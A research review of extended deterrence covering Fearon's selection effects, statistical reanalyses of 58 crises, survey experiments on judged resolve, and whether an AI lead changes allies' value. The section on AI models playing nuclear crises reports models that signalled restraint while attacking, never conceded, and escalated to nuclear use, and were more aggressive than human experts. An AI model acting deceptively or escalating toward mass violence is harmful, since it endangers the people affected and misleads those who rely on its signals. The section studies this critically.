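A patron's military strength has two opposing effects on its chances of winning a crisis. A strong patron is more likely to fight for any given protégé, which by itself should deter opportunists and make the remaining crises hard to win. But a challenger facing a strong patron will also avoid the protégés the patron values most and target one it may not care about. Fearon expected the second effect to dominate, so that strong patrons win most of their crises. He showed that it does in a simplified version of the model, where the challenger chooses how much to demand and only the patron's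 willingness to fight is uncertain.

This prediction is the same as Huth's, but for a different reason. In Huth's account, the challenger backs down because the patron is strong. In Fearon's, the challenger already knew that and backs down because it has learned that the patron cares.

### Did strong patrons face easier challenges?

Both explanations predict that strong patrons usually win, so Fearon had to look at what kinds of crises they won. The patron's threat worked in 18 of the 20 cases where a minor power challenged a major power's protégé, and in 16 of the 38 other cases. (His article prints 34 instead of 38, which must be a slip, since there are 58 cases in all.) A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples. Whether a minor power was challenging a major one predicted the outcome better than Huth's measures of mobilisation or long-term resources did.

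Fearon found it hard to believe that so many small states had misjudged the military balance. Bulgaria, Greece, Panama and Guatemala would all have had to overlook that their opponent was a great power until it responded. If small states regularly made this mistake, they should also have tried to deter great powers from attacking other countries, then backed down. But the data contain only one case of a minor power trying to deter a major one, Turkey's dispute with Italy in 1911, and Italy's status as a major power is debatable.

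It is more plausible that the challengers were unsure whether the great power would choose to intervene. Iraq threatened Kuwait in 1961, soon after Kuwait had negotiated its independence from Britain. Libya threatened to intervene in Chad again in 1983, after France had withdrawn its troops and let an earlier Libyan advance go unopposed. In both cases the challenger learned from the patron's response that the patron was willing to defend its ally, which it could not have learned from the number of soldiers the patron had.

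Nuclear weapons show a similar pattern. After 1945, threats worked in 12 of the 15 cases where the patron had nuclear weapons and in 2 of the 9 where it did not. Yet Fearon thought a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to back off in at most two of those crises, Berlin in 1948 and Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55. He argued instead that challengers avoided challenging nuclear powers' vital interests. The patron shared a border with its protégé in only 1 of the 15 nuclear cases, compared with 5 of the 9 others.

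However, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. Every nuclear patron in the data was a great power, while seven of the nine patrons without nuclear weapons were countries that were not great powers after 1945: Portugal, the Netherlands, Egypt, Israel, Spain and, twice, Greece. The nuclear powers may have done better because they had larger armies and more money and could act farther from home.

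Hindsight can also bias judgments about which interests looked doubtful. A historian who knows that Guatemala backed down over Belize may be more inclined to call the challenge a probe. Shared borders are a better test because a researcher can check a map without knowing who won. But distance also makes it harder for a patron to fight, so it doesn't measure interest alone.

### Alliances, trade and old rivals

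Fearon's argument makes a riskier prediction about interests. A good measure of the patron's interest should predict both that the patron will fight if the challenger attacks and that the patron's threat will fail to prevent the attack. A theory in which the more interested side wins would not predict both.

He checked the first part against the 24 cases where the challenger went ahead. Patrons were somewhat more likely to fight for allies, close neighbours and important trading partners. Across all 58 cases, threats on behalf of allies and neighbours were indeed slightly less likely to work. Arms sales showed the opposite pattern. Patrons were less likely to fight for protégés they had armed heavily, but threats on behalf of those protégés worked slightly more often. Fearon suggested that a patron sometimes sends weapons because it does not intend to send soldiers. Portugal did not fight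 India for Goa in 1961, and the Soviet Union did not fight China for Vietnam in 1979.

Trade does not fit this pattern. Patrons were more likely to fight for their trading partners, but their threats on behalf of those partners were no less successful, and in Fearon's fuller analysis, which accounted for several other factors, they were significantly more successful. Fearon thought this was either chance or a sign that challengers systematically overlook trade when they guess what a patron will do.

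The result for alliances is less reliable than it first appears. Alliances have correlations of only 0.17 with fighting and −0.12 with success, and in samples of this size chance alone would produce correlations at least as strong about four times in ten. In the fuller analysis, the harmful effect of alliances is statistically significant but implausibly large, with an alliance cutting the odds of success by a factor of more than a thousand. An estimate like that usually means the analysis has too many variables for too few cases.

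Old rivalries give the argument firmer support. The patron's threat worked in 16 of the 18 cases where the patron and the challenger had not faced each other in a crisis before, but in only 18 of the 40 where they had. (Fearon's text gives 18 as the number of failures, which is inconsistent with his totals.) Huth had concluded that patrons did worse if they had bullied the challenger or given in to it in the previous crisis, but Fearon found that the patron's earlier behavior made no significant difference. Success was less likely after any earlier crisis, perhaps because two states that keep clashing over something have shown that they both care about it.

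Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) also uses his argument to explain a fierce dispute about the data. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, longtime critics of deterrence theory, accepted only ten of Huth and Russett's cases and counted at most two of them as successes. They rejected most of the others because they saw too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the patron seriously meant to fight. But in those cases the challenger was probing, and the patron's threat had the best chance of working. By keeping only the crises in which both sides were serious, Lebow and Stein kept the ones in which deterrence was most likely to fail. Fearon concluded that their low success rate is weak evidence about how well deterrence works in general.

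### When more strength leads to war

Curtis Signorino and Ahmer Tarar's *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (2006) reanalyzed the same 58 crises with a different statistical method. Standard methods estimate each factor's direct effect on the outcome. Signorino and Tarar instead assumed that the challenger first estimates whether the patron will fight, then compares the likely results of attacking with the status quo. In their analysis, a large army can deter by making war worse for the challenger and by making the challenger more certain that war will follow an attack.

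They found that both power and interests mattered. Patrons were more likely to fight if they had nuclear weapons or a better balance of forces, and also if they had an alliance with the protégé or depended more on trade with it. In their account, trade, which Huth had dismissed, helps deterrence because it makes the challenger expect resistance. Like Fearon, they found that patrons were less likely to fight for a protégé that bought most of its weapons from them.

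Their most surprising result is that making a patron stronger can make war more likely. They illustrated it with hypothetical crises. When the patron and protégé have half as many troops as the challenger, the patron abandons the protégé 98 percent of the time, so there is hardly ever a war. When they have three-quarters as many, the patron is willing to fight but the challenger still expects to do well, and the chance of war jumps to 96 percent. When they have a quarter more troops than the challenger, it stays at home 76 percent of the time and the chance of war falls to 24 percent. (Trade and arms sales also rise from one example to the next, slightly at first and then substantially, so the troops do not account for the whole change.)

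Nuclear weapons have a similar effect in the model. If the patron in the weakest position acquires them, the chance of war rises from 2 percent to 99 percent, because the patron now fights and the challenger attacks anyway. For a patron with the strongest conventional forces, they reduce the chance from 24 percent to almost zero. A threat can therefore become much more credible without becoming more effective, if the patron becomes strong enough to fight but not strong enough to make the challenger afraid of fighting.

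The exact percentages deserve little trust. Signorino and Tarar's model correctly classifies 93 percent of the outcomes, but it uses 21 numbers estimated from 58 crises, so it can fit many patterns that would not recur in new cases. Its result for alliances is plainly unrealistic. In the model's example with the strongest forces, adding an alliance cuts the chance of deterrence from 76 percent to zero and makes war certain.

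Signorino and Tarar suspected that this was Fearon's effect. Challengers who threaten a state that has a powerful ally may already have accepted the risk of war. The model begins after both sides have made their threats, so the challenger's determination looks like a result of the alliance. They acknowledged that they could not correct this without data on the earlier decisions, and that it might also distort their other results.

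They also found two crises that come unusually close to an experiment, because Huth's measures of interest are practically the same for both and the main difference is the number of Japanese troops at the scene. In June 1937 Soviet troops seized some islands on the border of Manchukuo, the state Japan had set up in north-eastern China. Japan matched the Soviet force, and the Soviets left. In July 1938 Soviet troops occupied a disputed hill on the same border. This time Japan sent about 10,000 men against 20,000, the Soviets refused to leave, and the two armies fought.

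This is good evidence that local forces matter, but it doesn't show why. Japan had gone to war with China in the meantime, and it apparently kept its force small to avoid a second war with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could have concluded from this that Japan was weaker locally or that it was less willing to fight, and either would have encouraged them. The hill also had some strategic value, so they may have wanted it more than the islands.

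### Power and interests in nuclear crises

The case for stakes should be strongest when both sides could destroy each other. In *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*, Betts (1987) used declassified documents to examine what leaders thought when they made nuclear threats over Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait and the Middle East. He concluded that American presidents were not consciously bluffing, but were also not prepared to face the consequences if their threats failed.

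This is a problem for explaining these crises by either power or stakes, because both explanations assume that a leader has some idea of how much danger the ally is worth. If the presidents had never decided this, a challenger could not have worked it out, however well it understood American interests and forces. Betts also rejected the common belief that the United States had little to fear in the 1950s. Its lead in bombs and bombers evidently did not make it safe enough to threaten war lightly.

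Betts disagrees with Signorino and Tarar about the Berlin blockade of 1948. The Soviet Union had ten times as many troops at the scene as the Western powers. Signorino and Tarar estimate from their model that American nuclear weapons made it almost certain that the Soviets would not escalate, and that without those weapons the United States would almost certainly have surrendered the city. Betts thought that the American threats were vague and their effect unclear. The historian John Lewis Gaddis noted that the bombers Washington sent to Europe could not carry atomic weapons, but he speculated that without the bomb the United States might not have attempted the airlift.

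Betts's caution seems more justified than confidence in the model. Fearon's work suggests that nuclear patrons tended to face less determined challengers, and a model that omits how challengers chose their targets will attribute some of the resulting difference in outcomes to nuclear weapons. The Soviet records discussed earlier contain no plan to seize the western sectors of Berlin. The model also measures West Berlin's importance to Washington only by trade, arms sales and whether there was an alliance.

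By the next Berlin crisis, that meaning was fairly clear. George and Smoke (1974) write that the American public firmly supported defending the city in 1958–59, and that losing it would have caused a political crisis in West Germany. The United States was also well ahead in nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev still issued his ultimatum. Either American strength and stakes were less visible in Moscow than they seem now, or Khrushchev wanted a change in Berlin badly enough to accept the risk.

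Foreign Policy In Focus' *Ability of Nuclear Deterrence to Defuse Crises Exaggerated* quotes the historian Francis Gavin, who thinks the Soviet Union's own interests explain when it put pressure on Berlin. It pressed hardest when it was weak and might have been open to an American first strike. After 1962 it left the city alone, even though American nuclear superiority was disappearing. Gavin thinks it did so because the main disputes about West Germany's political and military status had been resolved. If nuclear superiority had protected Berlin, the danger should have grown as that superiority faded. Superiority may still have helped persuade Khrushchev to let his deadlines pass during the crises themselves.

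Researchers still disagree about whether stakes or military power better explain the outcomes. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, complained that scholars had argued for decades without explaining how nuclear superiority would lead to victory or systematically examining all the cases. The usual explanation is that a state with more nuclear weapons would suffer less in a nuclear war and so dares to take more risks. *Threading the Needle* (2025) offers a narrower explanation: superiority mainly helps a state that is resisting a demand and has weak conventional forces. Such a state threatens to escalate as a last resort, and its opponent, feeling inferior, believes the threat. This describes the American position in Berlin in 1948 quite well.

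*Threading the Needle* also argues that conventional strength can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent, but only if the state making the demand can win a limited operation without crossing the thresholds that would bring escalation, and can retaliate after a nuclear strike. The opponent must then accept a local defeat or start a much worse conflict. If this is right, a challenger with these advantages might defeat a patron that cares more about the protégé, because the patron's remaining options are too dangerous to use. According to the article, such opportunities should be rare, since an attack small enough to avoid escalation is often too small to succeed.

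Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, object that supporters of nuclear superiority confuse deterrence with compellence. Weapons that can prevent an attack may be useless for forcing a concession. This distinction affects how to read the statistics, because a lead too small to force a rival out of a territory might still keep it from moving in.

### What the 58 crises cannot separate

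The evidence is strong enough to conclude that both military strength and interests matter. Great powers won 18 of their 20 crises against minor ones, which would not have happened if strength were irrelevant. Interests mattered too, since patrons fought more readily for neighbours and trading partners, and Danilovic found that regional interests affect both the start and the outcome of crises between major powers. None of these studies shows whether strength or interests matter more in general.

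Better statistics on the same crises would probably not settle the question, because each measure of power has a flaw. Nuclear weapons and large armies exist before a crisis starts, so they influence which protégés a challenger dares to threaten. A comparison of the crises that follow will mix the effect of strength with the effect of having easier opponents. Counting only the forces at the scene avoids some of this problem, because the patron can send them after the challenge. But how many it sends depends on how much it cares. A patron that rushes 50,000 soldiers to a border changes the military balance and reveals its stakes at the same time, so a statistician who records only the soldiers will credit power with both effects.

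The same problem applies to the challenger's forces. In Powell's model, a challenger brings less military power to bear when the patron is likely to be more resolved, so a patron with high stakes may have a favourable local balance partly because of those stakes. Huth's strongest finding in favour of military power could therefore owe a good deal to stakes. Working out how much would require knowing what forces the challenger would have sent against a patron with less at stake.

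The list of cases also omits the Berlin crises of 1958–62 and the Cuban missile crisis, on which Press relied heavily, although it includes the Berlin blockade. Because it leaves out allies that were never threatened, it misses most of what a guarantee is supposed to achieve. Neither Japan nor West Germany as a whole appears among the protégés threatened after 1945, although few allies mattered more to the United States. Challengers may have respected American power, recognised American stakes, or never wanted to attack these countries.

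## How do people weigh power, stakes and past conduct when they judge resolve?

Real crises tend to mix power and stakes, but an experimenter can separate them by inventing the countries. Each participant reads about a strong state and is randomly assigned a version in which it has either little or a lot at stake. The state is equally strong in both versions. If people who read the high-stakes version expect the state to hold out longer, the stakes must be the reason, apart from any chance differences between the groups.

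Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, used a version of this design called a conjoint experiment, which varies many traits at once. About 2,000 American adults compared pairs of countries in a dispute, labeled only Country A and Country B, and judged how resolved each was. The experiment randomly varied the countries' military capabilities, what they had at stake, how they had behaved in earlier crises, and whether they had tied their hands or sunk costs. Randomizing these traits produces many combinations that are rare in history, such as a weak state sending a strong signal over something trivial.

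Researchers usually measure a trait's influence in such a study by how much it changes the chance that people pick a country, averaged over all the other traits. In a hypothetical study where people picked countries with strong armies 57 percent of the time and countries with weak armies 43 percent of the time, the effect would be 14 percentage points. Stakes could not explain the gap, because the two sets of countries would have the same stakes on average.

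Kertzer and colleagues found that capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions all weighed heavily in judgments of resolve, and called their respondents "intuitive deterrence theorists". Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues (2026) note in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* that people reacted in much the same way whatever their education or views on foreign policy. In 2021 Kertzer and colleagues corrected misordered labels in a figure on past conduct, and the corrected figure agrees with the results they had already reported. Its scale runs to 20 percentage points in either direction, so a record of standing firm or backing down made a difference but came nowhere near determining people's judgments on its own.

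Past conduct affected respondents' judgments, which conflicts with Press's argument. The result also conflicts slightly with Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view that a country's record matters because it reveals what the country cares about. These respondents already had a description of the stakes, so the record should have added little. They seem to have read it partly as evidence of character, although the short description left some room for guessing about the stakes.

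The experiment probably gives stakes more weight than they have outside a survey, because it told people what was at stake. A real challenger has to guess at the stakes, and may rely on capability because it is easier to see. The size of each effect also depends on which cases the researchers compare. The gap between a superpower and a minor state will affect people's judgments more than the gap between two middling armies, so an experiment like this cannot produce a general ranking of power and stakes.

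Respondents also thought democracies less resolved than autocracies. Some political scientists had expected the opposite, reasoning that voters punish leaders who back down, which makes a democracy's threats more believable. Chubb and colleagues cite a later experiment by Renshon and co-authors in the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea, where people thought autocracies much more likely than democracies to carry out threats of force. If Chinese and Russian officials think the same way, they will find an American guarantee less credible because the United States is a democracy, whatever its military power or stakes. But all those respondents live in democracies and see their own politicians quarrel every day, so officials in Beijing may see democracies differently.

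### From survey respondents to governments

The few officials who decide whether to challenge a guarantee may not think like the public, so Kertzer and colleagues compared their American results with answers from Israeli politicians. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, describes an experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both kinds of costly signal affected how resolved the legislators thought a country was, as they did for the public. The legislators also agreed with the American public that democracies are less resolved.

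This agreement has some value as evidence because the two groups differed in both nationality and political experience. But it covers only signals and type of government, not how politicians weigh capabilities against stakes, which is the comparison that matters most for a defense guarantee. The legislators were also judging imaginary countries, without intelligence reports or the risk of war if they judged wrongly. Israel has fought its neighbours repeatedly, so its politicians may read military signals differently from politicians elsewhere.

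The legislators reacted to signals less uniformly than the American public did. According to Chubb and colleagues, how much a signal impressed them depended partly on their general attitude to military force. The same deployment might therefore convince one foreign minister but not his successor, even if power and stakes stayed the same.

Governments also take longer to decide than survey respondents do. *Shooting From the Hip* argues that intuition inclines people to retaliate and to believe in standing firm, while deliberation makes them more willing to consider negotiation and de-escalation. If so, quick survey answers may overstate how much a cabinet would favor retaliation and standing firm after a week of meetings.

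Cabinets deliberate in groups, however, and Chubb and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wayne and co-authors in which groups tended to rate an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did. Both findings could be true. If discussion leads ministers to expect a fight, they have a good reason to prefer negotiation, and that would help a patron whose threat each minister would doubt alone.

### Judging a country that people already dislike

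People have no feelings about a hypothetical Country A, so Chubb and colleagues tested whether feelings matter by asking about China. They surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries between April and September 2022. The countries were Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Vietnam.

Each respondent imagined a deadly accident between their own country and China. In nine countries, two government ships collided in disputed waters, and in India and Kazakhstan, border patrols clashed. A Chinese army unit then demanded to arrest the local commander, while Chinese officials privately threatened economic punishment and, if necessary, force. Respondents estimated how likely China was to use force even at the risk of war, to inflict serious economic punishment, and to eventually back down if refused. Because China makes the demand,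 the study concerns how people judge a challenger's resolve. The study was an ordinary survey with no random assignment.

The average respondent put the chance of force at 64 percent, economic punishment at 64 percent and a Chinese retreat at 47 percent. Here is how the averages differed between groups:

| Respondents | China will use force | China will punish economically | China will back down |
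|---|---|---|---|
| Think China militarily strong | 65.5% | 66.1% | 46.7% |
| Do not think China militarily strong | 59.8% | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Feel cold towards China | 68.1% | 66.8% | 41.1% |
| Feel neutral | 60.5% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Feel warm | 61.3% | 63.1% | 55.1% |

Feelings toward China predicted these estimates about as well as perceived power did. With other differences between respondents held constant, someone who rated China's military strength at the top of the seven-point scale would put the chance of force about 11 points higher than someone who rated it at the bottom. Someone with the coldest feelings toward China would put it about 13 points higher than someone with the warmest. The table suggests that, for the use of force, this link comes mostly from dislike, since people who felt neutral gave slightly lower estimates than people who liked China.

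Chubb and colleagues cannot tell whether disliking China leads people to expect the worst of it, or the reverse. Either way, a government that tries hard to look resolved will most convince people who already dislike it, and they may be the least willing to compromise.

Respondents who wanted their country's foreign policy to be closer to China's thought China more likely to back down. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people believed whatever suited the policy they preferred. In that case, people who wanted good relations with China would think resistance was hopeless, while those who wanted a tough line would expect China to back down.

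The evidence on stakes is thinner. Australia, New Zealand and Singapore claim no territory or resources in the South China Sea, where their imagined crises were set, so China had more to lose there than they did. People in these countries rated the chance that China would use force nearly 4 points higher than people elsewhere did, as one would expect if observers take stakes into account. But there are only three such countries, and two of them are very alike, so something else could easily explain the difference.

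Past conduct did not have the effect it had in the American experiment. China has used force against India, Vietnam and the Philippines or seized territory from them, but people there thought force no more likely than people in the other eight countries did. Across the region, people thought force about as likely as economic punishment, although China often imposes informal sanctions and has not fought a large war for decades. This is a crude test, because China's main wars with India and Vietnam took place in 1962 and 1979, before many respondents were born, and the three countries differ from the other eight in many ways besides their history with China.

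Indian respondents gave a 58 percent chance that China would use force and a 59 percent chance that it would back down. The two answers are compatible, because a state can use force first and back down later. A state can also refuse to back down without using force. In the 2012 standoff with the Philippines over Scarborough Shoal, an atoll in the South China Sea, China conspicuously kept its navy away but applied economic and political pressure. It outlasted the Philippines over three months and took control of the shoal. The Philippines had a defense treaty with the United States, but a threat to fight is hard to apply against a challenger that stays without attacking.

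### Why protégés are harder to convince

The survey also found no clear evidence that US defense treaties reassure people in the countries they cover. If they did, citizens of Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, which have such treaties, should have thought China less likely to use force against them. Their estimates of that likelihood were about 1 point higher than those in the other seven countries, a difference well within the range of chance.

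Chubb and colleagues rightly treat this as a weak test. The researchers did not ask respondents whether they expected American help, and a dispute over one ship's captain is a poor reason to call on the United States. Respondents may have trusted the treaty in a war but thought it irrelevant to this dispute. Still, the treaties did not make people in four allied countries noticeably more confident that China would hold back.

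Denis Healey's rule was that it took only 5 percent credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. A small chance that the patron will intervene can deter a challenger, who fears intervention, but it does little to reassure the ally, who suffers most if the patron stays out.

Some invented numbers show how much more credibility a patron may need to reassure a protégé than to deter a challenger. Suppose a threat with 5 percent credibility deters most attacks, and the protégé sees a 5 percent chance of an attack over the coming decades whatever else the patron does. In an attack, it would lose 400 if the patron fights and 1,000 if it doesn't. Its expected loss is about 49 if it thinks the chance of help is 5 percent, and about 22 if it thinks the chance is 95 percent. Now suppose it could protect itself in some other way, such as building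 its own nuclear weapons or making a deal with the challenger, for a total loss of 30. It would then stay with the patron only if it thought the chance of help was above two in three, even though a 5 percent chance might be enough to deter the challenger.

Even if the patron is certain to fight, the protégé still has an expected loss of 20 because the war would take place on the protégé's territory, so a more credible promise cannot remove that part of its fear.

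A patron trying to reassure one ally also has to consider what its other allies want. Schelling's argument about linked promises implies that allies judge a patron by how it treats the others. If they do, the patron should stand by all of them. But forces sent to defend one ally are not available to another, so an ally may prefer that its patron stay out of distant conflicts and keep its army nearby.

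In a 2020 article, *What Allies Want*, the strategic studies scholar Iain Henry used the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55 to argue that allies want a patron that is unlikely either to abandon them or to drag them into a war, not one that is loyal to everyone in every dispute. Governments such as Australia's did not want a war with China over Quemoy and Matsu, so American restraint over the islands could make the United States look like a better ally. One crisis cannot establish how protégés generally behave, but this one suggests that a patron can damage its standing with some allies by fighting for another, a possibility that Washington tended to overlook when it worried about its reputation.

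Reassuring a protégé can also strengthen deterrence. Chubb and colleagues cite experiments by Fu and co-authors in which the prospect of Americans fighting and dying for Taiwan greatly increased Taiwanese support for resisting a Chinese attack. A protégé that expects help is more willing to fight, which makes a quick conquest harder even if the challenger doubts that help will arrive. A patron therefore has reason to convince its protégé that it will help, even when the challenger already believes it.

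### AI models playing nuclear crises

Some researchers have begun to study these judgements in AI systems too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. Some games had a deadline, and others could run for up to 40 turns.

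On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the other side's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action from a list of 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The action did not have to match the signal, so a model could signal restraint and still attack. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and told only the side whose action it had changed.

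Payne measured credibility through the models' ratings of whether an opponent's recent actions had matched its signals and whether it followed through on its stated objectives. Opponents rated GPT-5.2 and Claude highly credible at matching actions to signals about half the time, and Gemini about a fifth of the time. Gemini's actions matched its signals 50 percent of the time, compared with 72 to 75 percent for the other two.

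A player that announces restraint and then shows it also counts as credible, so these ratings don't measure only the credibility of threats. GPT-5.2 did this in the games without a deadline. It had more nuclear power than its opponents, 57 percent to 43, but lost all four of those games against other models because they predicted that it would hold back and so escalated. With a deadline, it escalated far more and won six of eight games. Claude's actions mostly matched its signals at low levels of conflict, but went beyond them 70 percent of the time in the middle range, where nuclear use begins.

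Payne's most striking claim is that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. Deterrence theorists often expect that if both sides believe each other's threats, neither will start anything. The evidence for Payne's claim comes from the three games in which a model played itself:

| Game | Credibility of the two sides | First nuclear use | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
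| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games do not support the general claim. The pair with low credibility used nuclear weapons first, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played to the 40-turn limit. The Claude game shows that two players who take each other's threats seriously can still escalate quickly. But the three models differ in much more than credibility, and one game each is too few to tell what caused the difference in speed.

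The simulation is even weaker evidence about human leaders. Across 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Governments do make concessions under pressure, as Khrushchev did over Cuba, and a guarantee works only if the challenger is capable of giving way. The scenarios also supplied some of the models' reasoning. In some of them, backing down risked a cascade of defections by allies, so a model that reasoned about its reputation was responding to the scenario, which doesn't show that Schelling was right. Schelling's ideas were probably also in the models' training data. Unlike human leaders, the models were in no danger of dying in the war.

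Payne thinks such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning. He cites a comparison in which Lamparth and co-authors gave language models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices.

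Experiments on people are a better guide to how a human challenger would react to AI in a patron's forces. Payne cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system backs it, because the leader has less control over whether to carry it out. This resembles Schelling's example of an army that burns the bridge behind it, which makes its threat to fight credible by removing the option to retreat.

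## Would a lead in AI make allies less valuable to their patron?

AI could change how much a patron would lose by abandoning an ally, as well as how well the patron could fight. The loss would be smaller if the patron's machines did the work of foreign bases and armies, and larger if its AI industry relied on the ally's factories. No country today has a big enough lead in AI to produce the first effect, but the second already exists.

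### How large is the American lead?

Testers usually measure the lead in months. They find the older American model that a new Chinese model matches, then count the time between the two releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center. That puts it six months behind. Other estimates from 2026 are similar:

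| Chinese model | Ability compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 (tested in April) | Overall | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Zhipu's newest model (September) | Writing complete attack programs | About 5 |

The DeepSeek figure also comes from CAISI (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026). UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability. It had earlier found a gap of 6 to 10 months for models from early and mid-2025, so the American lead in hacking seems to be shrinking. The September comparison comes from an American developer with a commercial interest in the subject. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited that comparison in November when warning that nobody should still assume Chinese models are safely six months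 behind in cybersecurity.

The size of the American lead in AI depends a lot on the test. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two of the best American models at building the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some analysts concluded that China had caught up. But American and British government testers then tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so for 20 on average. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), put China six to eight months behind and thought it was relying more on American technology to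 stay that close.

The American lead in computing power is far larger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also estimates that Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November that the gap between American and Chinese models might grow to nine months.

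The United States does not yet have the kind of AI lead that would change the military balance. Armed forces take years to test new software, buy the machines that use it and train people to work with them. A rival six months behind may have an equally good model before the leader has finished these steps. Anyone, including a protégé's enemies, can also download the best Chinese models.

A lead of a few months could become more valuable if AI sped up its own development, because each month would bring more progress. With seven times the computing power, the United States could also run many more copies of its models, and might use them to design weapons or find weaknesses in an enemy's networks. It therefore has some of what it would need for a decisive lead, but no one has shown that it can turn these advantages into lasting military power.

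### When missiles replaced foreign bases

Long-range missiles are the nearest precedent, because they allowed the United States to launch a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union from home, which had previously required foreign bases. In the 1950s its main nuclear bomber, the B-47, could not fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back without refuelling, so the air force kept bombers in countries such as Britain, Morocco and Spain. The United States also placed 105 medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey.

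The United States then built missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from Montana or from a submarine. By the end of 1963 it had withdrawn all 105 missiles it had based in allied countries and left its bomber bases in Morocco. Technology was only part of the reason. Morocco had asked the Americans to go, and Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove the missiles in Turkey to settle the Cuban missile crisis. But he could give them up because the United States now had better missiles to replace them.

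The new missiles also created a need for new bases, because the first submarine missiles had short ranges and the navy wanted ports near its patrol areas. It opened bases at Holy Loch in Scotland and Rota in Spain. Missiles with longer ranges later made these bases less necessary. The submarines left Rota in 1979 and Holy Loch in 1992.

The guarantees to Britain, Italy and Turkey outlasted the missile sites. Turkey still controlled the way out of the Black Sea, and Washington still wanted to keep Italian industry out of Soviet hands. The alliances survived the loss of one military use while these other interests remained, but this is only modest reassurance for allies today, because AI might replace several of their military uses at once.

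### Bases, listening posts, soldiers and factories

AI reduces the need for foreign bases less than missiles did, because better software does not make an aircraft fly much farther. Removing the crew helps a little, since a machine doesn't need sleep. But the cheap drones that AI could control in large numbers mostly have short ranges and need to take off nearby, so a lead in AI could make an airfield on a Japanese or Philippine island more useful.

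The United States can already carry out some attacks from home. The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) cites Operation Midnight Hammer, the June 2025 raid on Iran in which bombers flew from Missouri. Those bombers had to refuel in the air several times. Defending an island for weeks would require far more flights than one raid, and each flight from Missouri would take most of a day.

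Allies also provide places to listen and watch. AI can translate and sort more intercepted messages than human analysts can, so a patron may need less help from allied linguists. But the patron still needs antennas within range of the signals, and radar usually can't detect objects far beyond the horizon, even with better software. AI may even make a good listening post more valuable, because the patron can analyze more of what it collects. Satellites were a better substitute for foreign sites. From 1960 they photographed parts of the Soviet Union that American spy planes had reached from airfields in Pakistan and Turkey.

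Allied soldiers are easier to replace. An ally's army helps the patron partly by taking some of the casualties. If machines did most of the fighting, the patron would have fewer lives at risk and less need to share the danger. Someone would still have to hold towns and guard roads, and local troops know the country and are there when the war starts. But a patron that could send tens of thousands of armed drones might not care much whether its ally had six brigades or three.

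An ally's factories are valuable today but may become less so in the long run. South Korea and Japan build most of the large merchant ships that China does not, and the United States builds very few. AI can help design a ship, but the builder still needs dry docks, steel and welders. The Department of War plans to meet some of its needs through allied production while using AI and other new technology to expand American arms production. If robots eventually made factories cheap to build and run anywhere, the patron could do more of this work at home. That would require large advances in machines and energy as well as in AI models.

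A patron also wants to keep an ally's resources out of a rival's hands, an interest Snyder called indirect dependence. A lead in AI would not remove this interest. Automation might strengthen it, because a conqueror that could automate captured factories would need less help from the conquered population. At present it would still need their engineers, especially to make chips.

### Why AI makes some allies more valuable

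TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the chips that provide almost all of the computing power behind leading AI models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It receives 70 percent of worldwide revenue from making chips for other firms. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Taiwan makes 62 percent of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculations in phones and data centers. Industries that use chips directly in production account for almost $6 trillion of the world's output.

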